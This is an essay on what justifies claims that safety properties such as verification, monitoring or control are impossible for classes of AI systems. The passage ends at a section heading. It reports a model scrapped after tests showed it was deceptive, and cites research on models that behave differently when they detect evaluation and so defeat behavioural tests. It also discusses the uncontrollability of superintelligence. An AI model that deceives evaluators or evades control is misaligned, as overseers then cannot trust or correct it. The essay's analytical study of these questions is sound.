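# What justifies claims that a safety property is impossible for a class of AI systems

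## What it means to say that a safety property is impossible

AI safety research includes claims that a feature people want for safety, such as complete oversight or guaranteed control, is impossible for a whole class of AI systems, including systems that nobody has built. Philosophers call such claims modal because they are about what is possible, impossible or necessary, unlike ordinary factual claims, which are about what is actually so. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty candidate impossibility results that bear on AI and marks several as unproved.

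A recent public example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, meaning that it did not behave as people wanted. Russell's comments on the decision appeared in The Information under the headline *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian report on the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), dropped the "might", and its title means that fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible. According to that report, Russell's position is that machines which are perfectly aligned with people, know exactly what people want and help them get it are an unattainable goal.

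Russell's reason is the way people set objectives in what he calls the standard model of AI, where a person states a goal and the machine works out how to reach it. This worked well enough in laboratories, where robots could do little. In the open world, a slightly misstated goal can do great harm, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell has held this view for years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that no one can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function (the formula that scores a machine's results). He would rather have machines with no goals of their own that try to satisfy human preferences while still learning what those are.

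So Russell does not think that every AI system must be unsafe. In the October interview he also called for compulsory state certification of models before release, as with airliners, which would make little sense if no model could pass. He called perfect alignment "unattainable", and his argument for that applies to machines that pursue an objective fixed in advance, but neither headline conveys these limits.

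A *learned system*, such as one of today's chatbots, is one whose behaviour comes from parameters (numbers set by training) rather than from rules that a designer wrote. A *class of systems* contains everything that fits a stated description, such as "all programs" or "all transformers of fixed depth" (the transformer is the network design behind current language models). A *safety property* is any feature people want for the sake of safety. Brcic and Yampolskiy define safety as a system's avoidance of states outside a desired set, and control as one system's ability to steer another into the states that the first desires. Computer scientists often use "safety property" more narrowly, for a requirement that something bad never happens; "prohibition" is a less confusing name for that.

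### Four claims under one word

Let C be a class of systems, and let S(x) mean that system x has the safety property. Let M be a set of methods for checking systems, and let R(m, x) mean that m correctly determines whether x has the property. Let T be a set of training procedures, and let O(t) be the set of systems that t might produce. The signs ∀, ∃ and ¬ stand for "for every", "there is" and "not". Someone who calls the property impossible for C may mean any of the following.

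| Claim | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No safe member | No system in the class has the property | ∀x ∈ C: ¬S(x) |
| No universal verifier | Every method gets at least one system wrong | ∀m ∈ M ∃x ∈ C: ¬R(m, x) |
| An unverifiable member | There is one system that every method gets wrong | ∃x ∈ C ∀m ∈ M: ¬R(m, x) |
| No guaranteed training | Every training procedure might produce a system without the property | ∀t ∈ T ∃x ∈ O(t): ¬S(x) |

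A claim that safety is impossible for a class of AI systems can mean that no member is safe, that no training procedure can guarantee safety, that some member is unverifiable by any method, or that no single method can verify every member. These claims are not equivalent. If one member is unverifiable, then no method can verify every member, but the reverse does not hold, since each method might fail on a different system. If no member is safe, then no training procedure that produces members of the class can guarantee safety. Verification becomes trivial in that case, because a method that always answers "unsafe" is correct for every member.

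Much recent theoretical work argues that no universal verifier can exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a theorem that no universal algorithmic procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) makes the same kind of claim, and it presupposes that there are safe programs to certify. Concluding from either paper that safe AI cannot exist confuses two separate claims in the table.

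Russell's argument belongs in the last row. If nobody can write down a correct objective, training toward a written objective carries no guarantee, though a system's objective might by luck match exactly what people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a related reason, which is that training for alignment optimises imperfect proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Anyone who argues this way has to say which procedures T contains. If the class has a safe member, a "procedure" that writes out that member's parameters without learning anything guarantees safety. Unless T excludes such procedures, the claim that no procedure in T guarantees safety is equivalent to the claim that no member is safe.

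### Two systems that look the same

A small example shows how much the four claims can differ. A tester asks two systems, A and B, the same hundred questions, and their answers match word for word. A is safe because it would also behave well on every other question, but B is unsafe because it would delete the user's files in response to one question outside the hundred.

Let e(A) and e(B) be the evidence that each system gives the tester, and let f be any rule the tester uses to turn evidence into a verdict. Since e(A) = e(B), we have f(e(A)) = f(e(B)). The correct verdicts differ, so f is wrong about one of the systems. Randomizing the verdict does not help. If the tester answers "safe" with probability p, the chance of error is 1 − p on A and p on B. These add up to 1, so the tester errs at least half the time on at least one of the systems.

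A is safe, so the class has a safe member. No rule that uses only these hundred answers is a universal verifier. Neither system is unverifiable, because the rule "always answer safe" is right about A and the rule "always answer unsafe" is right about B. None of this settles whether some training procedure could produce A every time. So for this pair of systems, one of the four claims is true, two are false and one is open.

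Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general result of this kind for language models. Santos-Grueiro treats an evaluation as a finite protocol and asks whether two hypotheses about a model's alignment could assign the same probabilities to everything the evaluator might observe. If they do, no decision rule that uses only observed behaviour can distinguish them. Such pairs can arise when a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is under evaluation. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, states its assumptions about what models can express and what evaluators can see, and denies that it makes behavioural tests uninformative. The paper suggests the same remedy as the toy case, which is to use another kind of evidence, such as information about a model's internals.

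### Why one system is never undecidable

A question about a class is *decidable* if a single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every member. The best-known undecidable question is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this for every program and input.

Undecidability in this sense is always a property of a class, so it is a mistake to call a single model's safety undecidable, as people sometimes do. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, points out that a single yes-or-no question always has an algorithm that outputs the right answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. For one trained model and one exact definition of safety, either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" is correct.

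A program that prints "safe" whatever system it is given seems to verify nothing, even when its answer is correct. If so, verification requires more than a correct answer. The obvious additional requirement is that the method would have answered differently if the system had been unsafe, which already involves a comparison with a second system.

A single statement can be undecidable in another sense, which is that neither it nor its negation follows from a chosen set of axioms. Poonen explains how the two senses connect. Suppose that one program can list the axioms, and that another can turn each case of a decision problem into a statement whose proof or disproof would settle the case correctly. If the axioms settled every case, a computer could solve the problem by listing theorems until it reached the relevant statement or its negation. So if the problem is undecidable, the axioms must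 leave some cases unsettled. There must be infinitely many of these cases, since a program could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions.

Some impossibility results show that an instance is unverifiable only relative to the chosen axioms. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is an example. It measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Its argument covers any verification system that is sound (it never proves a falsehood) and whose theorems a computer could list. Every such system fails to verify some instances that carry more information than it can handle, however much computing power it has. These instances differ between systems. Anyone who learned that an unproved statement was true could add it to the axioms to get a stronger system that is still sound but has different gaps.

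### Kinds of impossibility

The four claims differ in what is supposed to be impossible. The strength of the impossibility is a separate question, for which the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) are a useful start.

Something is *logically* impossible if it is inconsistent with the laws of logic. Given how the case describes A and B, it is logically impossible for a rule to be right about both on identical evidence. Something is *physically* impossible if it is inconsistent with the laws of nature. An operator on Earth cannot halt an AI agent on Mars within a second of its first mistake, because no signal travels faster than light and Mars is never closer than about three light-minutes. Many philosophers place metaphysical impossibility between the two. It is supposed to depend on what things are and not only on logic, though some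 philosophers doubt that it is a separate kind of impossibility.

*Practical* impossibility depends on circumstances the speaker holds fixed, such as someone's abilities, budget or equipment. Checking large neural networks is the standard AI example. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units, a common component, is NP-complete. This means the task is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that such tasks have no efficient general method, but nobody has proved it, so the practical conclusion rests on a *hardness assumption*. The paper also cites a 2026 proof that the corresponding task for one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Mathematicians have proved that EXPSPACE-complete tasks have no efficient general method,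 so here the conclusion needs no unproved assumption. Both results concern worst cases, and the paper accepts that restricted systems and particular properties may still be easy to verify.

*Epistemic* impossibility is relative to what someone knows. An engineer who has seen that a model had no network connection may say that it can't have sent the email, meaning that the evidence rules this out. That isn't a claim about what models in general could do. The "might" in The Information's headline is also epistemic: for all the writer knows, alignment is impossible in some stronger sense. Santos-Grueiro's theorem proves a logical impossibility, because what it rules out is inconsistent with its assumptions. The paper describes the result as epistemic, but it is epistemic only in being about knowledge.

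Whatever is logically impossible is also physically and practically impossible, but something can be physically or practically impossible without being logically impossible. Public statements most often overreach by ignoring this difference. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses "unverifiability" both for questions that no algorithm can answer and for questions that an algorithm could answer given an absurdly long time. The paper separates the two cases in its proofs, but a reader who sees only the word may mistake a limit on computing resources for a limit on all computation.

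### What a no-go theorem establishes

The usual support for a logical impossibility is a no-go theorem, a proof that stated requirements and assumptions cannot all hold together. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that impossibility theorems "boil down to some contradiction". With assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ and requirements R₁, …, Rₖ, the form is

A₁, …, Aₙ, R₁, …, Rₖ ⊢ contradiction,

where ⊢ means "logically imply". From this it follows that at least one item on the left is false. Logic does not settle which. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of a field where such theorems are common, defines them in the same spirit, as arguments that a set of assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption has to go.

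The two-system case is a small example of a no-go theorem. It requires the tester to be right about every system in the class using only the hundred answers, and it assumes that the class contains two systems that give the same answers but differ in safety. A developer could still tolerate some errors, look inside the systems, or find a way to build systems that never produces anything like B, and would have to give up only after refusing all three options.

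*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti 2021) splits the left-hand side further, for physics, into a goal, a framework, physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and sometimes background knowledge. A theorist can escape the contradiction by denying any of these. Dardashti's main example is the attempt in the 1960s to combine the symmetries of space and time with the "internal" symmetries that relate kinds of particles. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five explicit conditions, that the two combine only in a trivial way, and physicists largely abandoned the project. Within a few years, three groups with other aims had found a nontrivial combination, now called supersymmetry. None of their first papers mentioned the theorem. Besides the five conditions, Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a particular mathematical structure, the Lie algebra, represents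 symmetries. The three groups got around the theorem by using a more general structure, without quite noticing that they had.

*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) draws a similar lesson from economics. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. This is a pure "no safe member" result, with voting rules in place of AI systems. Most social choice theorists responded by loosening a condition or restating the goal, and few concluded that fair voting was hopeless.

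A theorem about AI supports a claim about real systems only together with an *applicability premise*, the claim that real systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Needing this premise doesn't make a theorem weak. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) calls it rather trivial that a conclusion deduced from questionable assumptions is itself in doubt, but people forget it. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems in their survey had implicit assumptions that limit where the theorems apply. They class Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous and tied to degenerate conditions.

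### Starting from necessities or from possibilities

In 2002, the philosopher Bob Hale distinguished two ways of coming to know modal claims, which are claims about what is possible or necessary. *The epistemology of modality and the problem of modal epistemic friction* (Vaidya and Wallner, 2018) describes both. On the *necessity-first* approach, we first learn what must be so, and come to know that something is possible by determining that no necessity conflicts with it. On the *possibility-first* approach, we first learn what could be so, and come to know that something is necessary by determining that no possibility conflicts with it. Vaidya and Wallner also allow for a mixed approach in which neither kind of knowledge comes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that ground modal knowledge in essence, what a thing is at its core, are usually necessity-first,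 while most theories that ground it in what people can conceive are possibility-first.

The distinction between starting from necessities and starting from possibilities was not drawn with AI in mind, but it applies here too. Let p be the statement that some system in a class has a given safety property. To call p impossible is to say that not-p is necessary. One can reach this conclusion by starting from necessities and finding a necessary truth that p contradicts, or by starting from possibilities and establishing that p has no possible instance, which is a much stronger claim than that it has no actual one. If the dispute is about verification or training, the instance is a method or procedure instead of a safe system.

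On either approach, the absence of conflict counts towards calling a safety property possible. Calling it impossible requires either a conflict or the absence of any possible instance. One genuine instance refutes the claim that there are none, but a long run of failures doesn't prove that claim, because there may be a way to succeed that nobody has thought of.

There are four competing views about what could justify the claim that a safety property is impossible for a class of AI systems. The first is that nobody is entitled to say what AI systems cannot be without knowing what they essentially are. The second is that a proof that requirements conflict is enough, without any appeal to essences. The third is that particular impossibilities can be derived from a well-supported background theory. The fourth is that the claim can rest on experience, especially of trying and failing to achieve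 the property.

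## The view that we must know what AI systems essentially are

Several philosophers think that when logic alone does not settle whether something is impossible, people learn the answer by finding out what a thing is and inferring what it cannot be. To explain why gold could not have had a different atomic number, for example, a chemist would start with what gold is. If these philosophers are right, nobody can justifiably call oversight or control impossible for a class of AI systems without some knowledge of what those systems essentially are. They wrote about gold, iron and Socrates, and applying their view to AI is a further step that they did not take.

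### From what a thing is to what it must be

Many philosophers used to treat "essential" and "necessary" as the same, but Kit Fine argued in 1994 that they differ. Socrates could not have existed without belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates, but an account of what he is would not mention sets. Belonging to this set is therefore necessary for him but not essential to him. In Fine's sense, the essence of a thing is the core of what it is, and necessary truths hold because of the essences of things. This one holds because of the set's essence, since having Socrates as its only member is what makes it that set.

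Let □P mean "necessarily P", and let □ₓP mean "P is true in virtue of what x is". The principle that connects essence with necessity is

□ₓP → □P.

If being human is part of what Socrates is, then Socrates is necessarily human. Vaidya and Wallner point out that the principle behind this inference is generic, because it does not specify what belongs to the essence of any particular thing.

Saul Kripke had already described, in 1971, how a scientific discovery can lead to knowledge of a necessary truth:

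1. If P, then necessarily P.
2. P.
3. So, necessarily P.

Let P be the statement that gold is the element with atomic number 79, meaning that every gold atom has 79 protons. Scientists discovered P by experiment. No experiment establishes the first premise, but someone who accepts Fine's principle can defend it by arguing that having 79 protons is what it is to be gold. An atom with 80 protons would be mercury, even if the metal looked like gold.

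Most truths do not satisfy the first premise. There is gold in Fort Knox, for example, but the vault could have been empty. So anyone who uses Kripke's pattern needs a way to tell truths like the one about atomic number from truths like this one.

This approach would be very useful for claims about AI systems that do not exist yet. A survey of existing systems cannot establish what all future ones will be like. But if the essence of a fixed-depth transformer rules out a certain ability, no such transformer will ever have it. Fine's example is also a warning, because the set's essence, not Socrates's, explains the necessity. Similarly, a limit on human oversight of AI might come from the nature of the human overseers rather than the AI.

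### Why imagining and reasoning need information about natures

Vaidya and Wallner argue that three popular accounts of modal knowledge all depend on information about essences. They call this the problem of modal epistemic friction, where "friction" means whatever stops a thinker from counting everything as possible.

One account relies on conceiving. Suppose someone pictures a transparent bar and calls it iron. A glass bar would look the same, so to be confident that the picture shows iron, they need some reason to believe that nothing in the nature of iron prevents it from being transparent. Vaidya and Wallner compare this with imagining that mathematicians have announced a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can imagine the announcement, whether or not the conjecture is true, because the imagined scene doesn't include the mathematics.

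Another account relies on counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. In Timothy Williamson's version, a supposition is impossible if developing it leads to a contradiction. Whether it does depends on which background facts the thinker holds fixed. The supposition that gold is not the element with atomic number 79 leads to a contradiction only if the thinker holds fixed that gold is that element. Otherwise, the impossible supposition looks possible. But a thinker who holds fixed that there is gold in Fort Knox will also reach a contradiction by supposing that there is none, and will wrongly conclude that Fort Knox had to contain gold. Williamson's answer is to hold fixed the "constitutive" facts, such as atomic numbers, which Vaidya and Wallner take to be facts about essence.

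The remaining account is Kripke's deduction, and the difficulty is with its premise "if P, then necessarily P". Someone who has no justification for that premise has none for the conclusion "necessarily P".

Any account of modal knowledge then has to identify the source of the friction and explain how people come to know it. Vaidya and Wallner do not explain how people come to know essences, and they concede that if nobody can know them, approaches that start from knowledge of possibilities will look more attractive.

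Mallozzi (2020), in *Superexplanations for Counterfactual Knowledge*, offers part of an explanation. Mallozzi agrees that we cannot choose between equally realistic scenarios by imagining them. Someone moving house can imagine the couch either passing through the doorway or getting stuck, and needs a tape measure to tell which would happen. For questions about kinds of things, Mallozzi thinks that we need to know essences to make that choice, and that scientists usually discover them by ordinary empirical research. An essence is "superexplanatory", meaning that this single property causes many of the other properties typical of a kind. All samples of silver have the same melting point, conductivity and chemical behaviour because their atoms have atomic number 47, which is a reason to treat the atomic number as the essence of silver and the other properties as its effects.

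This improves on simply appealing to essence, because people can investigate whether a property has such effects. It also leads Mallozzi to reverse a common order of inquiry. To learn how the mind relates to the body, philosophers have asked whether there could be zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Mallozzi thinks scientists should find out what consciousness is first, and that the question about zombies will probably be pointless by then.

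Mallozzi's account does not yet cover logical and mathematical necessities, which is a large exception for AI. The tester who had to judge two systems from identical answers could not be right about both, and this could be proved without a theory of what the systems essentially were. The case for requiring knowledge of essences is therefore strongest when someone claims without proof that a safety property is impossible, relying on imagination or general claims about what AI is like.

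### Control that is hard to imagine

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it equally hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Wang did not say that humanity was bound to lose control, and in the same exchange he denied that this path was inevitable and urged the industry to leave it.

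Some philosophers would treat such a remark as evidence. According to Stephen Yablo, someone who can imagine a scenario that they take to make P true has some justification for believing that P is possible, though further information can defeat it. Under the matching rule for impossibility, if continued control were inconceivable, that would be some evidence that it is impossible. Wang's remark would provide less evidence, because "hard to imagine" is weaker than "inconceivable".

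How much less depends on why the scenario is hard to imagine. A person may have no idea how control would work, or may have thought through many arrangements and found that each fails for the same reason. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *On Controllability of AI*, noticed a similar ambiguity in the word "impossible". Sometimes it refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and sometimes it only means "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the second sense.

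The friction argument shows that, to make a stronger case, Wang would have to identify something about self-improving systems, or about people, that defeats control in every scenario. The word "unconstrained" does not clearly identify such a thing. If it means that nobody is able to constrain the process, then people lack control by definition, and we learn nothing about AI. If it means that nobody has chosen to constrain the process, the loss of control may depend on that choice. It would be more informative to explain, for example, why checks that work on one generation of systems must stop working on a later one.

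Optimists need friction too. Someone who pictures a superintelligence carrying out instructions, and concludes that controllable superintelligence is possible, is like someone who pictures a transparent bar, calls it iron, and concludes that transparent iron is possible. Vaidya and Wallner do not require people to know everything about a thing's essence before trusting their imagination. But they think it would be odd to say "I know nothing about particle physics" and still claim that a particle could have some property because one can imagine it. Wang's remark deserves more attention than a stranger's would because Wang knows a great deal about AI, but other people can assess that knowledge only if Wang spells it out.

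### Traits that Yampolskiy calls inherent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, relies on more than imagination. *On Controllability of AI* tries to establish impossibility in Yudkowsky's stricter sense and concludes that the AI control problem is unsolvable. *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) refers to the "inherent traits of unpredictability, unexplainability, and uncontrollability" of AI systems. "Inherent" suggests that these traits come from what AI systems are, as gold's chemical behaviour comes from its atomic number. Whether they do depends on the arguments for each trait.

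*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The premise about the system's nature is the definition, so we can know it without investigating anything. This makes the premise certain but limits what follows from it. Suppose we define a "megastone" as a stone too heavy for any person to lift. Then no person can lift a megastone, whatever it is made of, but people could still move one with a crane. Similarly, if we define superintelligence by comparison with unaided people, we can't conclude from that definition what people could predict or control with the help of other machines.

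The proof also assumes that predicting a system's decisions takes as much intelligence as making them. This assumption fails if the system is smarter only because it is faster, since a person with a year's notice might work out a decision that the system reaches in a second. Even if the proof succeeds, it shows only that people cannot predict every decision, a limit Yampolskiy accepts. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict each of its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win.

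Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion requires the further premise that a system is completely safe only if people can predict its specific actions. Chess programs are a counterexample for at least one kind of safety. If a program chooses only from a list of legal moves, its developers can be sure it will never make an illegal one, even though they cannot predict which move it will make.

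Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. One example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation that cites only the two most important facts behind a refusal leaves out 98 others that contributed, while one that reports all hundred facts and every weight in the network is just a copy of the model.

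To generalise this, Yampolskiy compares explanation with lossless compression, which means shortening data so that it can be recovered exactly. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one. No lossless method can shorten every string of length N, because at least two of them would share the same short version. Yampolskiy infers that some AI decisions have no exact explanation simpler than the full model.

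The counting argument correctly shows that some strings resist compression, but not that strings describing the decisions of trained systems are among them. A network with billions of weights might refuse every application that leaves the income box blank, and "the box was blank" would then explain those refusals exactly. Whether most decisions can be explained this simply depends on the particular system.

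Yampolskiy extends the conclusion to superintelligent systems that are not neural networks because, he argues, their decisions would be comparably complex. He supports this premise about intelligent systems in general by pointing out that people often can't explain themselves either. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected made up reasons for their actions afterwards. But brains are only one other kind of system, and they inspired artificial neural networks.

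Yampolskiy also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain. The objection is that it would not always make the best available decision, which might itself be unsafe. If the objection is right, a system cannot both explain its decisions exactly and always make the best ones. But a developer could accept somewhat worse decisions in return for explanations, so the limit is not inherent in AI systems.

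The later paper on monitoring, *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, also argues from a definition. AI systems acquire abilities that their designers did not plan, such as GPT-4's ability to play chess, and Yampolskiy writes that "by definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected". His reason is that such properties arise from interactions that nobody explicitly encoded in the design. But people can often predict things that nobody designed, as road planners do when they forecast traffic jams. If "emergent" means "impossible to detect in advance", the statement is true, but the argument then needs evidence that AI systems have emergent abilities in that sense. Yampolskiy also accepts that developers may be able to predict some specific capabilities.

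The difficulty of explaining today's best AI systems could be essential to them, as its atomic number is to gold, or accidental, as being in Fort Knox is to some gold. It cannot be essential to AI as a whole, since Yampolskiy describes a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe as "fully controllable, explainable and safe". The claim has to be about advanced systems, and for those *On Controllability of AI* concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. By Mallozzi's standard, the essence of such systems would be an underlying property that causes their unpredictability, their opacity and much else about them. "Smarter than any person" describes how a system compares with people, and very different designs could fit that description. Whether learned systems have such an underlying property is a separate question.

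*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), a journal version of the controllability paper, starts from the fact that nobody has formally established that advanced AI can be controlled. This is a fair criticism of researchers who take control for granted, but it does not show that control is impossible, any more than the lack of an impossibility proof shows that control is possible.

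### Landgrebe and Smith on what machines can never do

The most elaborate attempt to derive a permanent limit on AI from the nature of minds and machines concerns a capability and not a safety property. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as intelligent as human beings, is impossible. If they were right, people could stop worrying about controlling such machines. In simplified form, their argument runs:

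1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

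Landgrebe and Smith say that by "not possible" they mean "not ever", even for machines with the general intelligence of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In their view, modelling the mind mathematically would take a discovery even more far-reaching than the invention of calculus.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is how anyone knows the premises are true. Three of them are about what things essentially are: that general intelligence requires emulating the brain, that complex systems cannot be modeled predictively, and that the brain is a complex system.

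Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, focuses on the claim about complex systems and distinguishes two versions of it. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the logical version, and they say they mean mathematical impossibility, as with the halting problem. But Turing gave a proof for the halting problem, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book, only a survey of existing methods and an appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who despaired of modelling complex systems. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and concludes that the book at most shows AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematics.

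Rapaport also observes that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough to predict. The claim about complex systems would then be true by definition, but they could no longer assume that the brain is complex. They would first have to know that nobody will ever model it that well.

Rapaport disputes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that emulation is the only route to AGI. He thinks that AI researchers mostly want machines that achieve what human thinking achieves, by whatever means, and that imperfect models may be enough for that, since people also get by with imperfect models of the world. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, which overlooks rockets.

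Progress in AI has since made this objection much stronger. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after their book came out. By July 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it was saying. Anthropic built its model Claude without emulating a human brain, and in November 2026 Levent Alpoge, who works at the company, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Giella describes as widely considered the hardest unsolved problem in mathematics.

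Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a narrow field and that they never denied AI's successes in narrow fields. That reply is harder to make about a model that also holds conversations and writes software than it was in 2022, when their examples were translation and image recognition. The proof is strong evidence against the idea that a machine has to copy the brain to match what brains do, and their conclusion depends on that idea. The proof does not refute their claim that complex systems cannot be predicted.

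### Knowing a nature and being sensitive to it

Supporters of Williamson object that the friction argument asks too much. People judge correctly that a falling rock would have rolled into the lake if a bush had not stopped it. They rely on a rough sense of how objects move, which Williamson calls folk physics. Folk physics is strictly false, so nobody can know it, but it guides the imagination well enough. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri similarly argues that a person can know that the grass is green without knowing anything about wavelengths of light, as long as their eyes respond reliably to the right ones. Perhaps, then, a thinker only needs to be reliably sensitive to the natures of things. An experienced engineer might correctly sense that a certain kind of AI system could never be made controllable, even if they could not say what about it prevents control.

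Vaidya and Wallner reply that reasoning differs from seeing. People cannot adjust which wavelengths their eyes respond to, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible for it. But they can examine the beliefs they hold fixed when they reason about what might have been, and drop those that do not belong, so they are responsible for that choice. Mallozzi doubts whether ordinary thinkers reliably hold the right facts fixed, especially when the question is far from everyday life.

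The objection still leads Vaidya and Wallner to weaken their conclusion. They now require only that a thinker have "some epistemic access" to the relevant essences, not that the thinker *know* them. Even folk physics has to be stored in the mind before it can guide imagination, and people have to acquire whatever part of it is not innate. "Holding fixed the right set cannot be magic," Vaidya and Wallner write. People learn how rocks fall by watching things fall from childhood and having many wrong expectations corrected. No engineer has had expectations about a superintelligence corrected in this way, so anyone who trusts a hunch about one needs to explain where else the information behind it could have come from.

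## The view that a conflict between requirements is enough

On the view that a conflict between requirements is enough, people can show that no AI system has a certain combination of safety properties by proving that the requirements contradict one another under stated assumptions. The proof covers every system that fits the assumptions, including systems that nobody has built. Similarly, if three people each demand sole use of the same car for ten hours a day, no timetable can satisfy them all, because they want 30 hours and a day has 24. Anyone can work this out without knowing what the car is made of.

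A theorem by the philosopher Levin Hornischer is a good test of this view because it leaves its two main terms, robustness and trustworthiness, undefined. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer 2026) starts from a familiar weakness of image classifiers, which can misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a small sticker. Engineers want models to be robust against such changes, and people want to be able to trust them. Hornischer argues that robustness and trustworthiness, however we understand them, cannot have four plausible features together unless trustworthy behaviour is trivial.

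### Eleven steps from a 2 to a 7

A model that recognises handwritten digits classifies an image as a 2 *robustly* if it also classifies every relevantly similar image as a 2. Engineers often count two images as similar if the distance between them, measured by comparing their pixels, is below a fixed radius.

Hornischer's first theorem has two assumptions. The first is that whenever the model shows a trustworthy behaviour on a realistic image, it shows it robustly. The second is that any realistic image can change continuously into any other while staying realistic throughout. It follows that the model shows any given trustworthy behaviour on every realistic image or on none.

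To see why, suppose the radius is 0.1 and a path of length 1 joins two images, s₀ and s₁₁. The model reads s₀ as a 2, while s₁₁ is an image of a 7 that the model does not read as a 2.

1. Divide the path into eleven equal steps, which gives twelve images, s₀ to s₁₁. Neighbouring images are at most 1/11 apart, or about 0.091, so they are similar. (With ten steps they could be exactly 0.1 apart, and similar images must be closer than that.)
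2. Suppose that reading an image as a 2 is a trustworthy behaviour. The model reads s₀ as a 2, so it does so robustly.
3. Since s₁ is similar to s₀, the model reads s₁ as a 2.
4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃, and eventually to s₁₁.
5. But the model does not read s₁₁ as a 2. So the behaviour is not trustworthy.

A smaller radius only makes the chain longer. A radius of 0.001 takes 1,001 steps. The theorem also applies to digital images, even though they have a finite number of pixel values, because it holds for any definition of similarity under which a chain of similar inputs connects any two inputs. For a language model, similar inputs might be prompts with nearly the same meaning. The theorem then applies if a series of slight rewordings can turn any prompt into any other.

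Because trustworthy behaviour is required to be robust, the behaviour on each image must carry over to the next, and nothing in this step is vague once the radius is fixed. The argument may resemble the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes one grain at a time and never finds the moment when the heap stops being a heap, but that puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap".

The theorem shows that a useful classifier must give different answers to some pair of similar images, but not that this happens often. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the model reads everything below 0.5 as a 2. With a radius of 0.1, it reads the numbers between 0.4 and 0.5 as a 2 but not robustly, and these are a tenth of all inputs. With a radius of 0.01, the share is a hundredth. Engineers have to measure how large the share is for a real classifier.

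### Dropping the assumption about paths

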